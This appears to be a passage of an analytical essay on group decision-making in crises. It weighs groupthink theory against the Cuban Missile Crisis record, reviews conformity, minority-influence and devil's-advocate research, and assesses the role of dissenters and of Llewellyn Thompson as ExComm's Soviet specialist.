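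The choice of a blockade is Janis's best evidence, because the president changed his mind after days of argument. Open discussion probably helped, even if Gibson is right that the group lost sight of one serious danger.

Procedure explains much less of the final settlement. On 27 October Kennedy argued for a trade that most of his advisors opposed, then settled its terms with a few he had chosen. Janis wanted subgroups to return and debate with the full group, but this one never did. By promoting his own solution and keeping likely objectors away, Kennedy created two of Janis's conditions for groupthink. Yet the result was the most conciliatory offer under discussion that day.

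Two scholars have questioned whether ExComm avoided groupthink even in the first week. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a survey of the research (Esser, 1998), describes how the psychologist Clark McCauley split the crisis into two decisions. The group first decided quickly that it needed a tough military response, which McCauley considered groupthink. It then worked out carefully which response to choose. McCauley scored both decisions, along with the rest of Janis's cases, for eight conditions that were supposed to produce groupthink.

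| Decision | Conditions present (of eight) | McCauley's classification |
|---|---|---|
| Watergate cover-up | 8 | Groupthink |
| Escalation in Vietnam | 6 | Groupthink |
| Missile crisis: to respond militarily | 6 | Groupthink |
| Bay of Pigs | 5 | Groupthink |
| Advance into North Korea, 1950 | 5 | Groupthink |
| Missile crisis: which response | 5 | Not groupthink |
| Marshall Plan | 4 | Not groupthink |
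| Pearl Harbor defences, 1941 | 3 | Groupthink |

By this count, the group that chose the blockade was at as much risk of groupthink as the one that approved the Bay of Pigs, and the commanders at Pearl Harbor were at the least risk. McCauley concluded that three conditions matter most: isolation, a leader who promotes a solution, and members who resemble each other. He may be right, but anyone looking for a pattern among eight conditions and eight cases will usually find one.

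Qureshi (2026) goes further in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, arguing that ExComm wrongly assumed throughout that Khrushchev's missiles were part of a plan against West Berlin, when he was responding to the American missiles in Turkey and to covert operations against Cuba. She adds that the White House punished Stevenson for dissenting by smearing him as an appeaser. Her first point fits McCauley's, since a group that misreads its opponent's motives will probably rule out a trade too early. Her second is weaker evidence of groupthink during the crisis, because Stevenson had already spoken up and the attack on his reputation came afterwards.

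### Was group pressure to blame in 1961?

Janis's contrast also depends on his account of the Bay of Pigs, which he wrote from published histories and participants' recollections. In 1998, Roderick Kramer, an organisational psychologist, re-examined that decision and those on Vietnam, using declassified documents, oral histories and newer memoirs. He found less evidence that advisors had been striving to keep their group together. In his reading, Presidents Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political damage they might suffer, and feared looking like losers. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, place Kramer among the scholars who want to rebuild the theory around other motives, in his case the wish to keep political power.

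Schlesinger's behaviour fits Kramer's account at least as well as it fits Janis's. He never came to believe in the invasion. He had written down his disagreement but kept quiet in the meetings, which he blamed on "the circumstances of the discussion". McCauley calls this compliance, meaning public agreement without private acceptance, and he found it in both the Bay of Pigs and the Vietnam decisions. A leader whose advisors have talked themselves into a plan needs to bring in people who have not, but if the advisors are hiding their doubts, asking each of them directly might be enough. Kennedy failed to do that with Schlesinger.

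The two groups were also less alike than Janis suggested. Five of the seven men he named in connection with the Bay of Pigs later sat on ExComm. The CIA, whose representatives had dominated the 1961 meetings, had a new director by 1962. Kennedy had also learned that a confident briefing could be wrong. Any of these changes might explain some of the improvement, and a comparison of two cases cannot separate their effects from those of the new procedures.

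### What later research supports

Philip Tetlock, a political psychologist, tested the theory in 1979 by analysing leaders' public statements from Janis's cases. Speakers in the groupthink cases described the issues more simply and praised their own side more than speakers in the other cases. Contrary to the theory, they were no harsher about their opponents. Public statements are unreliable evidence of what leaders argued in private, as Kennedy's denials of a missile trade show.

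In 1992 Tetlock and four colleagues ran a more ambitious test, using ten cases. They described each group's behaviour as a book or article on the case portrayed it, then compared the descriptions with profiles of an ideal groupthink group and an ideal careful one. The results supported Janis's classifications. When they modelled the causes, however, the pursuit of agreement was strongly linked to organisational faults but had little link to cohesion or a stressful situation. The method is weak for the missile crisis because the books available in 1992 were mostly written before the tapes were released. The agreement with Janis may partly reflect that he and the historians had trusted the same memoirs.

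Psychologists have also tried to create groupthink in the laboratory. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, groups of students dealt with an invented crisis over a school employee. Some groups had leaders trained to press for their own decision, and others had leaders who encouraged discussion. The groups whose leaders encouraged discussion suggested more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members knew each other beforehand made no difference. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and fairly often found the same pattern, in which directive leaders narrowed the discussion while cohesion had a weak effect, no effect, or the opposite of the effect Janis predicted. In a study by Carrie Leana, members of less cohesive groups censored themselves more.

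Turner and Pratkanis point out that few experiments have produced the bad decisions groupthink is supposed to cause, even when the discussion became narrower. Their 1992 experiment with two colleagues is a partial exception. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, but so did groups with little cohesion and little threat.

Given results like these, Aldag and Fuller think researchers need a broader model of how groups solve problems. They object that researchers often read ordinary behaviour as a symptom. One study of the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster found more signs of groupthink as the launch approached, but any group about to decide will converge on something. They also question the assumption that everyone in a group is pursuing the same goal. That criticism seems fair for a theory about governments, where an advisor may be protecting a budget or a career. Esser thought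 it was too early to judge the theory, because researchers had tested so little of it and could not reliably measure several of the symptoms.

Janis's claim about leadership has held up best. A leader who announces a preference early tends to hear fewer alternatives. Isolation and a lack of methodical procedures probably do harm as well. His central idea, that friendship and team spirit make a group dangerous, has held up poorly in both case studies and laboratory experiments.

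### Do groups correct hawkish errors?

Janis believed that a well-organised group could probably decide better than any of its members alone. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested a version of that idea in three large online experiments, each on a bias that psychologists have linked to support for force. People take bigger risks when they think they are losing. They are more likely to believe an act was deliberate when it does serious harm (intentionality bias). They also think less of a proposal when it comes from an opponent (reactive devaluation). An ExComm member who disliked the Jupiter trade only because Khrushchev had suggested it would be showing reactive devaluation. Kennedy's reported fallback plan through the United Nations looks like a way to avoid that reaction.

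The experimenters compared individuals with groups, some of which had a hierarchy while others decided as equals. Groups showed the biases about as strongly as individuals did, and their structure made no significant difference. Diverse groups were just as biased as groups of similar people and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. Kertzer told the Harvard Gazette, in *Would Russia have invaded if it wasn’t just one man making call?*, that people's willingness to take risks when facing losses may even grow when they decide together.

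Discussion can correct a mistake if someone in the group does not share it. If everyone devalues an enemy's offer, asking more people to criticise it will produce more reasons to refuse. The results therefore also count against the idea that a group's choice is unrelated to its members' leanings, at least for these three biases. The experiments are a poor guide to how officials behave over thirteen days, because people doing tasks online don't fear a war or have to face colleagues the next morning. But the results do make it risky to assume that consulting more advisers will calm a leader down.

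### What a good outcome can prove

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined whether better procedure goes with better results by scoring American decisions in 19 crises for seven procedural faults. Cases with more faults tended to turn out worse for American interests and to raise international conflict more. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, reexamined the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, and found that the study had relied on sources that new evidence showed to be incomplete. If the scoring was unreliable there, the scores for the other 18 cases deserve some suspicion too.

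In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) studied 31 decisions made between 1975 and 1993. They coded the process from case studies, and a separate group of 21 foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. The outcomes were related to how a group was organised and how it handled information, but hardly at all to the difficulty of the situation. *Decision-Making in U.S. Foreign Policy Crises* (2022) reports that advisory structure and leaders' traits were linked to how violently the United States acted, even after allowing for differences in power between the two sides.

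Good procedure seems to predict better decisions, though the link is probably weaker than it appears in the figures. The people who code a meeting usually know how the crisis ended, as did the historians they read, so they can see the same quarrel as healthy debate after a success and as disarray after a failure. Careful groups also fail. Tetlock and his colleagues found that President Jimmy Carter's 1980 decision to send a rescue mission for the American hostages in Iran did not fit the groupthink pattern, yet the mission was a disaster.

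Janis chose the missile crisis because it had ended well, and then looked for what the group had done right. Such a case can show that a divided group and a sceptical president can get through a nuclear crisis, but not that their procedures were the reason. If Khrushchev had refused to withdraw the missiles on 28 October and fighting had started, ExComm's discussions up to then would have been the same, but psychologists might now teach the case as a fiasco, with the forgotten danger of the blockade and the meeting that Kennedy hid from most of his advisors as the main symptoms of groupthink.

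## Can a lone dissenter or an appointed devil's advocate change a group's mind?

Janis wanted someone to play devil's advocate at each meeting, arguing against the favoured course whatever that person privately believed. His advice assumes that one person's objections can change a group's mind, and that it hardly matters whether the person means them. Psychologists have tested both assumptions since the 1950s, mostly by giving students questions much easier than those advisors face in a nuclear crisis.

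### One ally against a majority

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, the psychologist Solomon Asch (1955) asked groups of seven to nine male students which of three lines matched a fourth. In each group, all but one of the students were secretly working with him, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud. People judging the lines without this pressure made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. The 123 people who faced a unanimous majority agreed with its wrong answers 36.8 per cent of the time, though about a quarter of them never gave in.

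Subjects made errors 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three, but larger majorities barely raised the rate further. One ally made far more difference. Subjects gave in only a quarter as often when they had a partner who answered correctly. Even a dissenter who picked a worse line than the majority did reduced the subjects' errors to 9 per cent.

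Asch had the allies of some subjects join the majority after six trials, and those subjects then gave in about as often as people who had never had an ally. When the ally left the room for an appointment instead, errors rose less.

These subjects could see the right answer, so an ally only helped them say what they already believed. In government, an ally does not always have even that effect. Senator William Fulbright spoke forcefully against the Bay of Pigs invasion at one of the last meetings, but Schlesinger, who agreed with him, still kept quiet.

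### Can a minority convert a majority?

Serge Moscovici, a French social psychologist, reversed Asch's design to study minority influence, the effect of a few dissenters on the rest of a group. In 1969 he and two colleagues showed groups of six a series of blue slides, which two confederates in each group called green. *Minority Influence* (Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues, 2016) gives the results alongside those of a 1976 follow-up, which also tested groups of four confederates and two ordinary participants.

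| Who called the slides green | "Green" answers from the others, 1969 | "Green" answers from the others, 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 0.25% | 1.22% |
| Two of six, inconsistently | 1.25% | 0.75% |
| Two of six, every time | 8.42% | 10.07% |
| Four of six, inconsistently | Not tried | 12.07% |
| Four of six, every time | Not tried | 40.16% |

The inconsistent pair in 1969 said "green" on only two thirds of the trials, and so had almost no influence. People who had heard the consistent pair started saying "green" sooner in a later test with shades running from blue to green. According to Moscovici and Personnaz (1980), this was especially true of people who had not given in during the group session.

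This experiment had two dissenters who always backed each other up, although writers often cite it as evidence for the lone dissenter. Asch's results suggest that a second voice matters a great deal. When Moscovici and Bernard Personnaz later paired a single confederate with a single participant, almost nobody openly agreed that the slide was green. But the two researchers reported a shift in afterimages (the colour people see after staring at something), as if participants had begun to see green. Later experimenters got the same shift when they presented the confederate's view as the majority's. The most likely explanation is that an odd answer made people look harder at a slide that contained a lot of green.

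Wood and colleagues (1994) pooled 97 experiments in *Minority Influence*. As Wood, Pool and colleagues (1996) explain in *Self-Definition, Defensive Processing, and Influence*, minorities in those experiments won small to moderate agreement when experimenters asked people directly about the issue, and won about as much in public as in private. The usual summary, that minorities change minds in private but not in public, is therefore not quite right. Agreement was greater on indirect questions, where people did not notice the connection to the issue. For example, someone who has heard that corporations cause most pollution might become less willing to blame individuals. Majorities did better than minorities only on the direct questions.

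A group in a crisis has to answer the direct question, often within days, so indirect influence may come too late to help. Another of Wood's results is more encouraging for dissenting officials. People held back from agreeing directly mainly when the minority belonged to an unusual social group. When the minority was only outnumbered, direct and indirect agreement were about the same. An outnumbered minister fits the second case, although colleagues can make him feel like an outcast by calling him an appeaser.

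Across the 97 experiments, minorities had more influence when they were consistent, but repeating a position is not enough. In studies by the psychologist Gabriel Mugny, minorities that held their position while conceding some points won more public agreement than those that refused to compromise on anything. Very rigid minorities sometimes pushed people toward the opposing view.

Dissent may also improve a decision without converting anyone. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that it makes people consider more possibilities even when the dissenter is wrong. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) tested this with 135 groups of three students who had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. In most groups, each student had only part of the information, and the best candidate looked mediocre until the students combined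 what they knew.

When all three students in a group first favoured the same wrong candidate, 7 per cent of the groups chose correctly. This rose to 26 per cent when the students disagreed but were all wrong, and to 62 per cent when one of them favoured the right candidate from the start. Groups that disagreed at the start talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and brought up more of the facts. Having one dissenter helped as much as having all three students disagree with each other.

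This is probably the best laboratory evidence for a lone dissenter, but the groups had to decide unanimously, so each dissenter had a veto, which a president's advisors do not have. Being right also mattered a lot, since nearly three quarters of the groups whose members were all wrong in different ways still chose badly.

### Assigned and real disagreement

Nemeth ran two experiments to compare the devil's advocate with authentic dissent, in which the dissenter believes the view they argue for. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) gives a first-person account of both. In the first, people in groups of four, separated by partitions and communicating by computer, decided how much compensation an injured person should get. They all started with low figures. In some groups, one member argued for a high figure, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had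 asked for a devil's advocate. The experimenters had written the arguments in advance, so they were identical in both cases.

People who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the question, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly listed reasons why they had been right. The devil's advocate was supposed to make people doubt their position, but seems to have given them practice in defending it.

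The second experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), tested whether a different kind of devil's advocate would work better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. In some groups the dissenter was an assigned devil's advocate whose real opinion was either unknown, known to oppose her argument, or known to match it. None of these differences mattered. People who had faced an authentic dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people in any other group. Assigning the role removed the benefit even when everyone knew the advocate believed her argument. Nemeth's explanation is that people do not treat a role-player as someone they might persuade, or who might show them to be wrong.

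Typing behind partitions is very different from meeting as a cabinet, but a study of working adults found a similar result. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone preferred the same option, in others one person disagreed, and some groups of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group looked for information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did, partly because it made people less confident.

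Charles Schwenk, a management researcher, reached a more favourable conclusion about devil's advocacy in a 1990 meta-analysis. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise the earlier research as showing that the technique leads to better group performance than simply working from an expert's recommendation. This is compatible with Nemeth's results. An assigned critic seems to be better than no critic, which was mostly what Schwenk examined, but not as good as a real one, which was Nemeth's question. Part of the benefit Schwenk found may also come from the structure that the technique gives a meeting, as Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's group point out.

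The two kinds of dissent may work best together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) describes an experiment in which groups of three repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice. An advocate's arguments may be easier to take seriously when somebody in the group already half believes them. If so, the technique will help least in a unanimous group, even though a leader has the strongest reason to use it there.

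### Building disagreement into government

In 1972 the American political scientist Alexander George proposed a more ambitious arrangement called multiple advocacy. Officials who really disagreed would argue before the president, and a neutral manager, usually the national security adviser, would keep the debate fair. George thought it would work only if the rival advocates had roughly equal information, staff, influence and bargaining skill, if the president took part, and if there was enough time to argue. The manager would have to strengthen the weaker side, or bring in new people when a view had no good spokesman.

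George's scheme uses authentic dissent, so it avoids the weakness that Nemeth found, but it has others. A national security adviser with strong opinions makes a poor referee. A president can also refuse to listen or, as Kennedy did on 27 October, settle the matter with a smaller group. ExComm's first week came fairly close to George's model because its members had several days to argue. A president with ten minutes to decide on a launch could not use the model.

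Israel created a permanent devil's advocate after the October 1973 war. Its intelligence chiefs had been confident that Egypt and Syria would not attack, and after they did, a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat recommended changes. Military intelligence then set up a small unit to challenge its own assessments. The unit is called Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is likely".

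The best-documented test of the Israeli military's Devil's Advocate Unit came in 2023. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, which relays a report by the broadcaster Channel 12, the head of the unit warned four times in the three weeks before 7 October that Hamas might soon start a confrontation. Two of the warnings were written and went to all the senior decision-makers in the army and the government. The warnings did not change the prevailing view that Hamas wanted quiet.

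The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, adds that the unit had shrunk to a handful of people and argues that Israeli intelligence had no effective way to question its assumptions. Real dissenters did no better that year. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, describe a sergeant whose warning a senior officer dismissed. The unit and the sergeant probably both lacked enough standing, and the Israeli failure does not show that authentic dissent would have succeeded where assigned dissent failed.

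The unit also lacks credibility because its job is to argue the opposite, so a busy minister cannot easily tell a real alarm from a routine exercise. Its record of right and wrong calls between 1973 and 2023 is mostly secret, and one famous failure is a poor basis for judging it. In *Intelligence Supervision*, Michael (2024) reviews a Hebrew history of the unit and still considers this sort of internal criticism indispensable.

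### McCone, Stevenson, Ball and Arkhipov

Experimenters usually give dissenters no special rank or expertise, so their studies show little about how much either matters. Real cases are better evidence on that question, but no one can test what the group would have decided without the dissenter.

In August 1962, before almost anyone else, CIA director John McCone correctly suspected that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and he told Kennedy so that month. He reasoned that the anti-aircraft missiles being installed there must be protecting something valuable, probably nuclear missiles aimed at the United States. His own analysts disagreed, and a formal estimate on 19 September described such a deployment as unlikely because Moscow had never done anything like it. McCone, who was on his honeymoon in France, objected by cable. CIA documents from the time record all this,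 so the account doesn't depend on memoirs.

McCone was consistent and senior, but for about seven weeks he persuaded hardly anyone. He was relying on inference without direct evidence, and colleagues knew him as a hawk who might be expected to suspect the worst. He had better results pressing for more reconnaissance flights, which officials had restricted for fear of losing a plane. His pressure and reports from agents in Cuba helped bring about the U-2 flight of 14 October, which found the missiles. When a dispute is about a fact, a dissenter may achieve more by asking for a test than by arguing.

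Adlai Stevenson offered a concrete alternative at a bad time. On 17 October he wrote to Kennedy that nuclear bases anywhere should be negotiable. Three days later he suggested giving up the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. According to the minutes, Kennedy sharply rejected the idea about Guantánamo but agreed that the United States would eventually have to admit it was willing to remove the Jupiters if the Russians raised the matter. The Russians raised it a week later.

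No record shows where Kennedy got the idea of a trade, so it is unclear whether this was delayed minority influence, in which a group rejects a dissenter but later adopts his idea. The dates allow it, since Kennedy first wondered aloud about a trade the day after Stevenson's letter, but the idea was fairly obvious. Stevenson was also inconsistent. He had stopped arguing for the Jupiter trade by 27 October, when Kennedy was the one holding out for it against most of the group.

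George Ball is the most useful comparison because he dissented over both Cuba and Vietnam. In October 1962 he argued that a surprise attack on Cuba would be like Pearl Harbor. This won over Robert Kennedy, and the group could choose a blockade instead. Ball was at least as persistent on Vietnam. He wrote a memorandum of more than sixty pages against escalation in October 1964, and in July 1965 Lyndon Johnson let him argue at length that the United States could not win. A week later Johnson announced he was sending 50,000 more troops.

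By 1965 Ball had few allies of his rank. He wanted to cut America's losses, which probably meant letting South Vietnam fall, and Johnson did not want to be the president who did that. James Thomson, a former White House official, wrote in 1968 that the administration had turned Ball into its resident devil's advocate. This let Ball feel that he had done his duty and the others feel that they had listened. Ball objected in his memoirs that he had meant every word, and that Johnson had adopted the label to explain the disagreement to outsiders. If so, Johnson gave Ball the role that did so badly in Nemeth's experiment, that of a devil's advocate who believes his own case.

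Vasily Arkhipov, the most famous dissenter in a nuclear crisis, may have saved millions of lives, but the evidence for what he did is weak. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers were dropping practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. They did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the exhausted captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his crew to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down and decided to surface after talking with the political officer and Arkhipov, who was chief of staff of the submarine brigade.

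Orlov's account does not include the vote described in popular versions, in which Arkhipov alone among three officers refused. Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave the order, and veterans disagreed about whether a captain could fire the weapon without permission from Moscow. Another version, which draws on Arkhipov's recollections, places the most dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American planes flew low over it, firing and shining searchlights. American records confirm the depth charges and the surfacing, but no published document from the time reports what the officers said to each other.

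Arkhipov had advantages that McCone, Stevenson and Ball lacked. He held the same naval rank as the captain, Savitsky, and was standing a few feet from him. If Orlov remembered correctly, Arkhipov also spoke before anyone had acted, and in favour of surfacing, which Savitsky could do at once and would soon have had to do anyway because the submarine's batteries were nearly flat.

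## How much does a trusted specialist on the adversary matter?

Llewellyn Thompson, ExComm's specialist on the Soviet Union, disagreed with Kennedy about what Khrushchev would do. He had better grounds than most for his view, having come home that summer after five years as ambassador in Moscow, and Rusk called him "our Russian in the Room". McNamara and Sorensen later gave him much of the credit for the peaceful ending. The tapes show that he affected the discussion on 27 October, but he was arguing against a trade that Kennedy then made in secret.

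### Thompson and Khrushchev

Thompson learned Russian while working in Moscow from 1941 to 1944, and he stayed when most diplomats left ahead of the German army. After he returned as ambassador in 1957, Khrushchev talked to him with unusual frankness. *Introduction to the posting The Kremlinologist* (2018), by his daughters and biographers Jenny and Sherry Thompson, describes an evening in May 1961 when Khrushchev invited him to an American ice show, took him to dinner at the interval and did not go back to the show. Khrushchev suggested that both sides cut their troops in Germany by about a third. Thompson answered that he refused to believe Khrushchev's Germans were any better than America's, and Khrushchev laughed and offered to shake on it.

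Thompson then advised Kennedy to discuss Berlin with Khrushchev at their coming summit with only interpreters in the room, because Khrushchev would find the subject difficult in front of his aides. The American embassy in Bonn wanted Kennedy to back Khrushchev against a wall. Thompson warned that this might force the president to choose between all-out war and a humiliating retreat. In The Foreign Service Journal (2018), a diplomat who had worked for Thompson recalled that he believed in always leaving an opponent a graceful way out.

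Khrushchev fooled Thompson even though Thompson knew him. At their farewell meeting in 1962, Khrushchev said at least five times that he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany, which would end Western access to West Berlin. He also mentioned that Soviet ships were going to Cuba, but Thompson had no idea they were carrying missiles and troops. Thompson's daughters think the meeting helped convince him in October that Khrushchev had sent the missiles mainly because of Berlin.

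Thompson's prominence in the crisis was partly luck. Kennedy knew another former ambassador to Moscow, Charles Bohlen, much better, but Bohlen left in the first week to become ambassador to France.

### What he told Kennedy on 27 October

By the afternoon of October 27, Kennedy had been arguing for hours that Khrushchev would not remove the missiles from Cuba unless the United States gave up its missiles in Turkey. Thompson replied, "I don't agree, Mr. President" (Bundy and Blight 1987, *October 27, 1962*). He thought there was "still a chance" of a settlement on the terms of Khrushchev's first letter. He said that what mattered to Khrushchev was being able to say "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion."

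He based this partly on Khrushchev's own words. Even the public message about Turkey blamed the crisis on the American threat to Cuba, so a promise not to invade would let Khrushchev claim that he had removed the threat. Kennedy agreed to try, but said he was certain that Khrushchev would raise Turkey again.

Thompson also thought the trade was a bad bargain. He read Khrushchev's wording as covering aircraft and technicians as well as missiles. A strictly equal trade might then end the American military presence at the Turkish base, while a trade of missiles alone would leave Soviet forces in Cuba.

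Early that evening, while Kennedy was out of the room, McNamara proposed disarming the Jupiters before an attack on Cuba. Ball and McCone were ready to accept Khrushchev's trade. Thompson objected that any hint of a trade would undermine the reply the president had just approved. He suspected that Moscow had increased its demands because a newspaper column by Walter Lippmann and a speech by Austria's foreign minister made it look as though Washington wanted to swap missiles. He thought the Soviets would change their minds if the United States stopped a ship or destroyed an anti-aircraft missile site, and he pointed out that destroying a site would kill some Russians. Lyndon Johnson called Thompson and Dillon "warhawks".

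When Kennedy came back, Bundy asked Thompson to explain the disagreement, so the president heard the case against the trade first. James Blight, who edited the transcript, thinks this kept the reply to the first letter under consideration when others were ready to assume it would fail. If so, Thompson was influential that evening partly because Bundy called on him.

### How the story lost Turkey

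In Errol Morris's documentary *The Fog of War* (2003), McNamara remembers two messages, one soft and one hard. In his account, Kennedy says that answering the soft one will get them nowhere, and Thompson tells him, "Mr. President, you're wrong." This is close to what Thompson said. But McNamara describes the hard message only as a military threat and leaves out the offer to trade missiles. The film then plays the recording but cuts Kennedy off just before he says the United States will have to take its weapons out of Turkey. A viewer will probably conclude that Kennedy had given up on diplomacy and that Thompson talked him out of a war, when Kennedy was arguing for a concession that Thompson opposed.

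Other versions repeat the mistake. The Harvard Gazette (2004) reported McNamara as saying that most advisors wanted to answer the hard message, although on the tape most of them preferred the soft one before Thompson disagreed with the president. Air Mail's *"Fog of War" Director Errol Morris on Loving Robert McNamara* (2025) quotes a longer piece of the transcript but replaces the words about Turkey with an ellipsis.

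Thompson's daughters include Turkey in their account. They describe a president who saw only two choices, a military strike or giving in to Khrushchev's demand, and they note that people called their father both a hawk and a dove. But they also credit him with the idea of ignoring the second letter. Their best evidence is the National Security Archive's *Sorensen interview with Jenny and Sherry* (2010), in which Sorensen remembered Thompson suggesting it and said that he and Robert Kennedy immediately agreed.

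Sorensen was speaking 48 years later, to Thompson's daughters, and had forgotten that Thompson was at the small meeting that evening until they reminded him. He had also told the story differently before. History News Network points out that in 1965 he said the president had chosen to concentrate on the first letter, and that he later let Robert Kennedy's claim to the idea stand in *Thirteen Days*. On the tape, several advisors, including Sorensen, suggest the idea before Thompson disagrees with Kennedy. Sherry and Jenny Thompson reply that relying only on the tapes is unwise, because many important conversations went unrecorded. That is true, but unrecorded conversations are not evidence that Thompson was first. His contribution was to give Kennedy a reason to think the idea might work.

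### Erratic or astonishingly good?

Historians disagree sharply about Thompson's judgment. Robert Kennedy called his predictions "uncannily accurate". Stern, writing for History News Network, called his advice "erratic, inconsistent, and contradictory" and listed him among the most persistent opponents of the trade. Philip Zelikow, in *"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives* (2018), called his record "astonishingly good". Stern and Zelikow had disagreed about these tapes before, when Stern found many errors in the 1997 transcripts that Zelikow co-edited.

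Thompson was right that Khrushchev could back down in public. The next day Khrushchev dropped his demand about Turkey and told the world he had protected Cuba. By then, though, he also had Kennedy's private promise to remove the Jupiters. Thompson was also right that this trade was unnecessary if Moscow had already decided to back down when Dobrynin's report of the promise arrived, but not if Khrushchev needed the promise to agree.

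Some of Thompson's other guesses were wrong. He thought Khrushchev might have been overruled by his colleagues, but notes of the Presidium's discussion show that Khrushchev himself argued for the demand about Turkey. Thompson also told Kennedy that the Soviets had "upped the price" and "upped the action", as if shooting down the U-2 were part of a tougher policy. In fact, Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission, and the defence minister reprimanded them the next day. If Kennedy had followed Thompson's suggestion and destroyed an anti-aircraft site, he would have killed Soviet soldiers in response to something Khrushchev had not ordered.

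Kennedy rejected the two riskiest parts of Thompson's advice by holding back from force that night and privately offering to remove the Jupiter missiles. Thompson was probably among the few who knew about the offer. Zelikow thinks Thompson was right to oppose a negotiated trade because it would have failed. A public trade may have failed, but Kennedy's secret one avoided most of the quarrel with NATO.

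Thompson opposed the trade from morning to night, and he wanted pressure because he thought it would push Khrushchev back to his first offer, so "erratic" seems unfair for this one day. But "astonishingly good" leaves out how dangerous that pressure could have been.

Thompson's explanation of why the missiles were in Cuba is harder to judge. He thought Khrushchev meant to reveal them after the American elections in November and use them to force the West out of Berlin. Zelikow makes a good argument for this view, based on timing. The Soviets expected to finish the missile bases in November, and from July they warned that they would settle Berlin in November too. The Presidium discussed both plans at the same meeting on 1 July. Zelikow argues that either the plans were connected or the Soviet leaders did not understand what they were doing.

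No document shows Khrushchev connecting Berlin to the missiles in Cuba, and notes of the May meeting where he proposed sending them list the subject as helping Cuba. The historians Don Munton and David Welch call Berlin the least plausible of the proposed motives. The timing makes some connection likely, but it does not show that Berlin was the main reason.

The question matters because almost everyone adopted Thompson's view. Kennedy repeated it to the Joint Chiefs and congressional leaders, and Thompson drafted the guidance that the State Department sent to America's allies on 24 October. Thompson's view also gave Kennedy a reason to act quickly, since he expected a worse crisis over Berlin within weeks if the missiles stayed. If Thompson was wrong, his mistake spread further than another adviser's would have, because he was the government's most trusted expert.

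### What a specialist can add

Advisors who know little about a foreign leader tend to reason from their own situation. Kennedy felt bound by his public promise about missiles in Cuba, and he may have assumed that Khrushchev was equally bound by his public demand. But Khrushchev had no free press or opposition party to remind him of the previous day's demand. A specialist can point out differences like this that the rest of the group has missed.

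A specialist can also say what the adversary needs in order to stop. This is more useful to a leader than being told that Khrushchev is dangerous or reasonable, because the leader can address that need in a letter. Once Kennedy heard that Khrushchev needed to be able to say "I saved Cuba," he knew to put the promise not to invade first in his offer. This was a small concession, since he was already prepared to make that promise.

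A specialist can also remove an option with one remark about a small fact. When Rusk relayed a proposal to hand both sides' missiles to the United Nations for destruction, Thompson said the Soviets would never let outsiders examine their technology, and the discussion moved on. He was probably right, but nobody else there was well placed to check, and a specialist who was wrong could have ended the discussion the same way.

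### Matlock's influence and the missing expert on Vietnam

Jack Matlock had more time than Thompson. In 1962 he was a junior officer at the Moscow embassy, where he helped translate Khrushchev's messages. In 1983 he joined the National Security Council staff as President Ronald Reagan's Soviet specialist, and he later became ambassador in Moscow. He helped draft Reagan's conciliatory speech of January 1984. Before Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva in 1985, Matlock organised about two dozen short papers for him on Soviet history, politics and psychology.

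In his memoir *Reagan and Gorbachev* (2004), Matlock describes a breakfast in November 1983 at which senior officials agreed that the United States should not challenge the legitimacy of the Soviet system, seek military superiority or try to make the system collapse. The agreement turned Thompson's idea of a graceful exit into a long-term policy. But Reagan was already moving that way. The day before the breakfast, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. By Matlock's own account, the White House hired him because Reagan wanted to negotiate and had no one on the staff who knew how. Matlock therefore probably had more influence on how Reagan dealt with Moscow than on his decision to do so.

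McNamara used Thompson as a contrast to explain what went wrong in Vietnam. In 2004 he told an audience at Harvard that no one advising on that war understood the enemy as well as Thompson had understood Khrushchev. In his 1995 memoir, *In Retrospect*, he blamed this lack of expertise partly on the purge of the State Department's China experts in the 1950s.

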